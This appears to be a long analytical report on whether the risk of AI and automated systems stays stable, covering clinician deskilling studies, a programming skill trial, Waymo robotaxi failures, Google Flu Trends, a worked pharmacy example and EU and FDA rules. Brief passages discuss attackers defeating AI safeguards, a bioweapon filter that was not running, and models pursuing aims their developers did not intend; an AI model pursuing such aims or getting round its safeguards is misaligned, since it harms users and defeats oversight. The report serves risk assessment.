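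| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Reports | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If each report is dated to the middle of its year, U is about 2.7, which would normally count as clear evidence of deterioration. An airline whose staff reported every event would have the same reports if its events rose from one a year to six.

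Incident reports on the Norwegian railways rose by about this much, from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll considered three explanations: hazards were getting out of control, staff were noticing and controlling them better, or staff were reporting events they would once have ignored.

To choose between the three explanations for the rise in reports, Elvik and Voll divided the number of accidents by the number of reports. The ratio fell sharply until 2007, then levelled off at about one accident per 500 reports. They took the fall as a sign that hazards were being better controlled, but the ratio would also fall if staff reported more and nothing else changed. Elvik and Voll called the evidence inconclusive. Growing danger is still the least likely of the three explanations, because there was no matching rise in accidents.

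Automatically recorded events are better evidence, because their number does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them. An airline could search its flight recordings for every disagreement between airspeed channels, using the same definition each year. The recordings would also show how far each crew let the pitch and altitude stray, which is at least indirect evidence about q.

### When the total falls and one failure mode grows

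The total accident rate is the sum of r × q over every failure mode, so a large fall in common failures can hide a rise in a rare one. Suppose an airliner has two failure modes. The common one causes 95% of accidents at first and declines by 10% a year, while the rare one grows by 10% a year. The table shows the rates in accidents per million flights.

| Year | Common failure mode | Rare failure mode | Total |
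|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The total falls for fifteen years while the rare failure mode becomes four times as frequent. Anyone who looks only at the total will not see the problem until the rare failures have become the main cause of accidents. NIST therefore recommends analysing each failure mode separately.

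Norway's railways may be a mild example. Collisions with fixed objects, including landslides, were the only type of accident whose fitted trend rose between 1962 and 2011, possibly because wetter weather caused more landslides. The rise was not steady, with 31 such accidents from 1962 to 1966 and between 8 and 15 in each five-year period from then until 2001.

For airliners, the failure mode to watch is a stall after the automation disconnects and the stall protection is lost. According to Airbus's figures, loss of control overall is much rarer in fly-by-wire airliners than in the generation before them, so this failure mode has not cancelled the benefit of the protections. There have been two fatal cases in airline service, flight 447 and AirAsia 8501, which are far too few to tell whether this kind of stall has become more frequent per flight.

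## Late failures and weakened human backup in deployed AI systems

Airliners crash too rarely for crashes to show whether crews are becoming less able to take over when the automation fails. In some other occupations, researchers can switch the automation off and measure how well people do without it. Two recent studies did this with AI, one with doctors looking for growths in the bowel and the other with programmers learning a new tool. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had two kinds of unexpected failure in late 2025, after its cars had driven about 100 million miles without a human driver.

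### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

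Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether it was used. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Each centre's first 100 examinations after the change were left out to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

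| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the change | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the change | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the change | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, about as often per examination as before.

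Deskilling alone does not easily explain the results of the examinations with AI. Randomised trials had found that such software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with it than they had earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had also used AI and so performed worse than usual in the examinations without it. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

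The centres' work changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. They also did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of patients.

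In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considered it likely that differences between the patients still affected the result. She added that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The pattern across doctors is another reason for caution. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors, and the men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Doctors whose rates were unusually high by chance in the first period would tend to have lower rates in the second even if AI had no effect.

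Even if the fall was real, three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. The team cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI help, as if waiting for the software's marks to appear.

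In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a different reading, which they called skill reallocation. Doctors with reliable help may spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish team compared their result with the loss of manual skill that Haslbeck and Hoermann found among airline pilots, but described their study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

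### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory result.

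| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). For the other doctors, the ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The Polish ratio of 0.69 lies below both intervals, so the Norwegian doctors probably did not suffer a lasting loss of that size.

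The trial differed from the Polish study in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the Polish study, suggested that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

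A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions, because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, as Pedersen and colleagues pointed out, and this could hide a small loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found the study reassuring, but noted that it took place at a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

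Beginners may even benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though they evaluated only six doctors (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A temporary drop in attention is therefore still plausible, but there is little evidence that detection software makes doctors permanently worse.

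### Programmers who learn with AI help

Bainbridge's argument about automation also covers people who never acquire a skill because a machine does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. All of them had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. A random half could use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors in it.

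Programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks. However, the paper reports a gap of 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100 such trials. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

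The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs most to check AI-written code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them how the library worked. This part of the analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants came to rely on it to write or debug their code. The researchers sorted them into three groups, which averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

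A pilot with 20 programmers had shown an even larger gap in the same direction. Two earlier pilots failed because a quarter to a third of the group without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that AI help improved people's writing but that the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone.

The trial lasted about an hour and tested a single library. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish quickly, so they had less reason to learn than they would in a job. The trial did not include a comparison with help from a human colleague, which might also have made the work too easy to learn from. Shen and Tamkin did not test newer tools that write whole programs on their own, but they expect a larger loss with them because these tools require even less thought from the user. Anthropic sells programming assistants and would have benefited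 more from the opposite finding, so its commercial interest probably did not bias the result.

Nobody yet knows whether such losses add up across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that trials can measure learning only on a small scale, and that data on AI use cover huge numbers of people but mainly show how they apply skills they already have. A software company could therefore see steady output for years while its new programmers learned less, just as an airline might not notice a decline in skill until the pilots who had trained on older aircraft retired.

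### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over. It did not publish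 how many cars had stalled or for how long, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

A queue of this kind forms when

n · a > c

where n is the number of cars on the road, a the number of requests each sends per hour of driving, and c the number of requests that the staff can answer in an hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once in ten hours and that the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. Only about 100 requests arrive, and nearly every car gets an answer at once. If a blackout makes each car ask every half-hour, 2,000 requests an hour arrive and the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so it levels off when about 400 cars are standing still, each for about 20 minutes.

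In this example, the staff are as capable as they were the day before, and each request is as easy to answer. The fallback fails only because many cars need it at once. If Waymo had estimated its risk by multiplying the chance of a trigger by a fixed chance that the fallback fails, it would have missed this, because the fallback's chance of failing depends on how many other cars need help at the same time.

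Stalled cars can also trap one another. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School published a comment on pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff and software handle each car separately.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but only driving during a large blackout would have tested the queue of confirmation requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. It did not blame new software. It began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively, and it promised to revise its emergency plans. Fewer requests would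 shorten the queue, but they would also remove a human check from some of the junctions where the software is least certain.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus in that situation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. It noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about 2 million a week, and it concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

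In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 cases between the start of the school year in August and early December. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district reported that five of the cases happened that month, after the company said it had made updates. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles by updating their software. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

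The relevant measure of exposure is how often the cars encounter stopped school buses, which they don't do at night or during the summer holidays. Waymo had opened its Austin service to the public only in March 2025, so August was the service's first start of a school year. An old weakness could have surfaced because the cars were now meeting many more buses, or a recent software version could have introduced the fault. The district's count fits both explanations. The count also depended on cameras on the buses, and a district without them might have noticed very little.

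### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is an older example of a model that worked and then failed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers tried to estimate that share almost immediately from what people were searching for. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the model:

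logit(I) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q)

I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use any of 45 chosen phrases, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The engineers set β₀ and β₁ from past flu seasons. When both shares are small and β₁ is close to 1, the estimate of I is nearly proportional to Q, so if that share of searches doubles, the estimate roughly doubles, whether people are ill or have only read about flu in the news.

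Google Flu Trends' estimates closely matched the CDC's figures at first. They then fell short during the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was about twice the official figure.

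Lazer and colleagues attributed the errors partly to the way Google had chosen search phrases from about 50 million candidates, which made it likely that some tracked winter rather than flu. They also pointed to two changes in the search engine. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if the number of sick people stayed the same. The evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders could not rerun the model with the old search engine, and heavy news coverage may have had the same effect. Google stopped publishing the flu estimates in 2015.

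Nobody had to take over from this model in an emergency. People discovered its errors because the CDC had continued its own counts. A simple projection from those slightly old counts would have been more accurate than Google's estimates.

### Where the comparison with flight 447 fails

| Case | Use before the problem appeared | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Polish colonoscopy | About three months | Weaker fallback, if the fall was real |
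| Programming trial | About half an hour | Fallback that never formed |
| Waymo, power cut | Over 100 million miles | Rare trigger, and a fallback too small for the fleet |
| Waymo, school buses | About 100 million miles | More encounters with buses, or changed software |
| Google Flu Trends | About three years | Changed search engine and search behaviour |

None of these cases combines a rare trigger with people whose skills had declined. The colonoscopy and programming studies measured skill, but no emergency followed. In the Waymo case, a power cut overloaded the fallback, and there is no sign that the remote staff had become less competent.

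The Polish doctors also knew before each examination whether the AI would be on. They steered the camera every time and worked without AI in nearly half of the examinations after the change. The pilots of flight 447 had no practice at flying by hand in cruise and no warning that they would have to. The programmers are a closer comparison, because the copilots had probably never learned some of the skills they needed either. But a programmer who doesn't understand an error can usually stop and read about it.

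The fallback had coped when Waymo faced earlier, smaller power cuts, as it had in the thirteen airspeed losses before flight 447. The emergencies were very different, though. Flight 447 was one aircraft with its own crew, while the power cut affected a whole fleet that depended on the same remote staff. An A330 also has to keep flying, whereas a car can stop when its software cannot resolve a situation. Stopping is fairly safe for one car but much less so for hundreds on streets that ambulances need.

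Operators of AI systems can also make changes much faster than airlines. Waymo was updating its fleet within days of the power cut, whereas American airlines had until 2019 to introduce the stall training that regulators required after accidents like flight 447. But a faulty update can reach every car at about the same time.

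## How to test a claim that an AI system's risk is stable

Engineers can change an AI system overnight, yet customers and regulators judge it largely by its past record. That is reasonable only if the risk is stable, meaning that the chance of serious harm per use stays the same over a stated period. If it is stable, an operator can estimate next year's harm by multiplying the past rate by next year's number of uses. A stable risk can be high, as when a system causes serious harm once in every 1,000 uses, year after year. Ten times as much use of that system will cause ten times as much harm.

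### What has to stay the same

As with an airliner, an AI system's risk per use is the sum of r × q over all the hazardous conditions it can meet, where r is the chance that a condition arises and q is the chance that serious harm follows if it does. The risk stays the same if no r or q changes.

Six things determine these chances. A company that has not changed a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) has kept only the model the same.

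| What must stay fixed | How it can change under the same weights | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It cannot, if the software that runs it also stays the same | Compare the stored files, and rerun a fixed set of questions |
| Tools and instructions | A developer gives the model access to email | Compare version logs, and retest the whole system |
| Mix of tasks | Customers start asking for medical advice | Compare samples of use from both periods |
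| Users | Beginners replace experts | Compare how often users notice planted errors |
| Attackers | Somebody publishes a new way around the safeguards | Repeat attack tests with current methods |
| Human fallback | Each reviewer gets twice as many cases | Run unannounced exercises |

A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall risk even when no single task becomes more dangerous. Suppose an assistant causes one incident per million ordinary questions and 50 per million medical ones. If medical questions make up 2% of use, the overall rate is about 2 per million. If their share grows to 8%, the rate rises to 4.9 per million. An operator who has recorded incidents separately for each task can predict this increase by applying the old rates to the new mix.

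A system's performance can also change when somebody updates another system that it relies on. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital in which one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the scoring program recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The alarm program may then perform worse because its maker validated it with the old scores.

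Attackers make past failure rates a poor guide to future risk. Ice forms on an aircraft regardless of how well the crew will handle it, but an attacker looks for a request that defeats the safeguards and can then repeat it thousands of times. A condition that arose once in a million uses last month may arise every minute after somebody posts the method online. Years of safe use by ordinary customers are therefore little evidence that a system will withstand attack. A better test is to give testers the same time and access every few months, let them use every technique published since the last round, and compare how long they need to get a harmful result.

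### Ten million safe uses

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to draft repeat prescriptions, and a pharmacist approves each draft. All figures in this example are invented. None of the first ten million prescriptions has caused serious harm. The formula for a clean record, 3/n, gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the risk per prescription.

Very few of those prescriptions put the defences to the test. The main danger arises when a clerk has merged two patients' records by mistake, so that the AI system works from the wrong person's medicines. If this happens once in a million prescriptions, the chain has met it about ten times. Ten safe outcomes give an upper bound on the chance of serious harm, once records are mixed up, of

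1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Chance alone could easily make the number 5 or 15 rather than about ten, so the chain should search its files for merged records and count them.

| Merged records met, all without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Multiplying 26% by one in a million gives roughly 3 in 10 million, so the two bounds agree as long as merged records stay that rare. Suppose the chain buys a new record system that merges patients' records ten times as often. The bound on the overall risk rises to 2.6 per million, nearly nine times as high, even though the AI model hasn't changed.

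The true risk could plausibly be that serious. If one merged record in ten led to serious harm, the chain would still have had a 35% chance of seeing no serious harm so far. At that rate, it would expect one serious harm in the next ten million prescriptions with the old record system and ten with the new one.

The pharmacy chain knew which condition to count. For failures that nobody has yet seen, developers can try to extrapolate from tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated, for each test question, the probability that a model would show a particular harmful behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose with the number of questions, predictably enough to forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many questions.

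If a forecast can cover a thousand times as many uses as there were test questions, 10,000 questions could support a forecast for ten million uses, but a forecast for a billion would need at least a million questions. The forecast also depends on later users asking the same kinds of question as the testers. It can therefore reveal a rare failure before deployment, but it cannot show that the mix of tasks or the attackers will stay the same.

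### Deciding which old evidence still applies

Discarding the whole record after every change leaves an operator with little evidence, but keeping all of it means relying on results from a system that no longer exists. It helps to ask whether each change affects how often the dangerous condition arises, what happens afterwards, or both. In the pharmacy example, the answers might be as follows.

| Change | Evidence on how often records are merged | Evidence on what happens next |
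|---|---|---|
| New record system | Collect again | Keep, if the errors look the same |
| New AI model | Keep | Collect again for the AI, and check whether its drafts now affect how pharmacists read them |
| Twice the workload for pharmacists | Keep | Keep for the AI, collect again for the pharmacists |
| New branches in another country | Collect again | Collect again, unless staff and rules are similar |

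A change can greatly increase uncertainty about the risk. If the chain doubled its pharmacists' workload after the sixth merged record, only the last four outcomes would apply to the current fallback, so the upper bound on the chance of harm would rise from 26% to 53%.

A log of changes also won't reveal that a safeguard was never running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with them in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

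The filters had been missing on those platforms from the start, so there was no change for a log to record. Operators can catch this kind of gap by regularly testing every route into the system with harmless requests that a filter should block. The 133 million exchanges are a poor measure of the danger the gap created, which depends on how many of the people involved tried to get help with a weapon. That number may have been zero.

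### Unannounced exercises for the people

The chain could test its pharmacists by planting drafts based on merged records among the real ones and counting how many the pharmacists catch. A separate safeguard would have to keep every planted prescription from reaching a patient. The pharmacists should know that these tests happen, but not when, because people who expect a problem tend to handle it better, as the pilots in the stall experiments did.

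The chain would need 59 exercises without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that pharmacists overlook fewer than 5% of such errors. Detecting a decline in their performance would take more exercises. If the share of missed errors rose from 5% to 15% between one year and the next, the chain would need about 140 exercises in each year for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is feasible for a large pharmacy chain but not for a fallback of three people on a night shift.

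A pharmacist who encounters a planted error every week will probably stay more alert than one who encounters a real error once in a career. Results from frequent exercises therefore describe a workforce that has regular practice, and they remain valid only while the exercises continue.

The exercises should also vary how many people or machines need help at once. A large power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff, who had coped with smaller ones. For the pharmacy chain, the equivalent would be a faulty data transfer that merged hundreds of records in one night, so some exercises should send a batch of errors to the same branch.

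### What prevented harm in a near miss

A safe outcome is good evidence about a defence only if that defence produced it. Suppose the AI system flagged an inconsistency in four of the ten merged-record cases, and pharmacists caught five of the other six. In the last case, the patient went home with the wrong tablets and noticed an unfamiliar name on the box.

Nobody was harmed, but only luck prevented harm in the last case. If the chain counts that case as a failure of the defences, the upper bound on their failure rate rises from 26% to 39%. The chain has even less evidence about the pharmacists alone. They missed one of the six errors that reached them, which puts the upper bound on their miss rate at 58%, so the chain cannot rule out that they miss more than half.

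The thirteen airspeed losses before flight 447 would have looked less reassuring if the airline had recorded what ended each one. All thirteen ended because the ice melted, so the airline could have seen that it had no evidence about the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets them. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE explains that this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new operating system could be enough, according to the European Commission's *Recital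 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Changes that occur because a system continues to learn in use do not count if the provider specified them in advance.

The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is often unclear. CERRE imagines a retailer whose AI system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The staff might extend it to every vacancy, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. It is uncertain whether any of these steps would require a new assessment, even though adjusting the settings can shift the risk without changing the code or the training data. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, suggested that they cover changes to the model, the system around it, safeguards and human oversight.

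That list comes close to the six things that must stay fixed, but it leaves out the attackers and most changes in the users. The legal definition covers changes to the system, so a new method of attack or a less experienced workforce would not by itself trigger a new assessment. The rule also fits general-purpose assistants badly because, as CERRE notes, they usually have no initial assessment of a particular purpose to compare a later change with.

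The Act's monitoring provisions could fill part of the gap. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a law firm's copy of the text. Where relevant, they should also study how the system interacts with other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*. This would cover CERRE's hospital. But performance data will mostly reveal common failures. A provider could comply for years without learning how often the rare dangerous condition had arisen, unless it chose to count those occasions.

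Most of this lies in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices |
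| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The article on monitoring was not among the postponed sections, but it covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems apply only from December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. Providers must still have a plan, but can now adapt it more freely to their own organisation.

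Older systems are exempt from the new requirements as long as their design does not change significantly, even though their risk also depends on the conditions in which they are used. A company that sells the first unit of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling that model under the exemption. Its customers could meanwhile use it on different applicants, cut the staff who review its rankings, and face applicants who have learned to manipulate it. The exemption may also discourage improvements, since a significant redesign would bring the system under the full rules even if it made the system safer.

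### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices with AI get future changes approved along with the device. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a change control plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effect. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), written for a law firm's clients, notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

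Choosing the tests before an update requires the company to decide what would count as good evidence before it sees the results. A company that chooses them afterward can, even without meaning to, pick the ones that the new version passes.

But a plan can cover only what the maker intends to do. It might allow the maker of the pharmacy system to retrain the model every six months. It would not cover the new record system or the doubled workload, because those were the pharmacy chain's decisions.

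### How long a developer's risk judgement lasts

Anthropic now reassesses its risks on a schedule. In February 2026, it published its first Risk Report and said it expected to publish one every three to six months. These reports examine a few catastrophic risks in more depth than the documents it issues with each new model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the schedule as a commitment but the company's published safety goals as "no hard commitments".

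Within months, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its February estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's models had changed in the meantime, so the first estimate may have been correct when it was made, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a lasting property of the company's systems. The missing bioweapon filters also show that a company can publish a report while a safeguard is not fully in place, since the gap was open in February and closed only in April.

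The framework behind the reports also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology moves this fast, but it makes the reports harder to compare. Readers can follow a trend across reports only if words such as "low" keep the same meaning. They also can't use incident counts to confirm or refute a label that has no number attached.

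A judgement that risk is stable is more useful if it includes the conditions under which it holds. For example, an assessor might judge that the risk is below a given figure for certain tasks and users, provided that reviewers catch at least 95% of planted errors. The judgement would lapse after six months, or sooner if the model gains a new tool.

### Objections to the comparison with aviation

An AI system can still fail late in its life, even though developers replace AI models within months while airliners fly for decades. Replacing a model removes some old flaws, but the people who use and supervise the system stay, and their skills and habits carry over to the next model. The record systems and procedures around the model also carry over.

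Rapid replacement also wastes experience. Suppose every version of a system contains one flaw that causes a serious failure once in 10 million uses on average, and engineers fix each flaw after its first failure. A single version used 100 million times would almost certainly cause one failure. Ten successive versions used 10 million times each, each with a new flaw, would cause about six. Developers can reduce this number by testing each new version against old failures, but such tests cannot find the new flaw.

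The number of uses is a better argument. A service that answers 100 million requests a day will meet a one-in-a-billion condition about every ten days, whereas the A330 and A340 fleets took years to accumulate thirteen well-documented losses of airspeed. AI developers can therefore learn much faster than airlines about failures that arise at random and are easy to notice.

But some conditions arise only at certain times, no matter how much a system is used. Waymo's cars in Austin, for example, could not encounter the start of a school year before August. Many failures are also hard to notice, unlike an airliner crash. A patient who follows bad medical advice from an AI system may never connect the advice with the harm, and the developer then counts that use as safe. And when millions of people use copies of the same model, a newly discovered weakness can do a great deal of damage before anyone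 responds.

Central correction helps with that problem, because a developer can repair every copy of an online service or withdraw a bad update within hours. But somebody has to recognise the failure first, and the repair does not reach models that people have downloaded and run themselves. A software update also cannot restore a reviewer's lost skill.

Each correction also changes the system, which makes part of the old evidence obsolete. A developer can limit the danger by releasing an update to a few users first, though this finds only fairly common flaws. If a service handles 10 million uses a day and 1% of them go to the new version, a flaw that appears once in a million uses has about a 10% chance of showing up on the first day and an even chance within a week. A week of this would almost certainly miss a flaw that appears once in a billion uses.

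### Approval without certainty

A regulator can approve an AI system even if no record can prove that its risk is stable. It can decide how much risk it will accept, approve the system if the upper bound on its risk is below that level, and say which changes would require it to reconsider the approval. A spelling checker would need almost none of this, but the effort makes sense where a failure could kill someone or affect many people before anyone notices.

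If every small update reopened an approval, companies would spend their time on paperwork or stop making improvements, and regulators would have less attention for the changes that matter. Predetermined plans such as the FDA's reduce this burden for updates that a company can foresee. Deciding which changes are large enough to reopen an approval still takes judgement, and a provider has an interest in describing its system so broadly at the start that hardly any later change falls outside the description.

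In the pharmacy example, more evidence could resolve the doubt. Suppose the regulator accepts one serious harm per million prescriptions. The original upper bound of 0.3 per million meets that limit. After the new record system arrives, the bound rises to 2.6, so the chain has to show that fewer than 10% of merged records lead to harm. That takes 29 safe outcomes in a row, and the chain already has ten. At the new rate of one merged record per 100,000 prescriptions, the other 19 would take about two million prescriptions, and patients would bear the risk in the meantime. The chain could get comparable evidence within weeks by planting merged records in the drafts, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.
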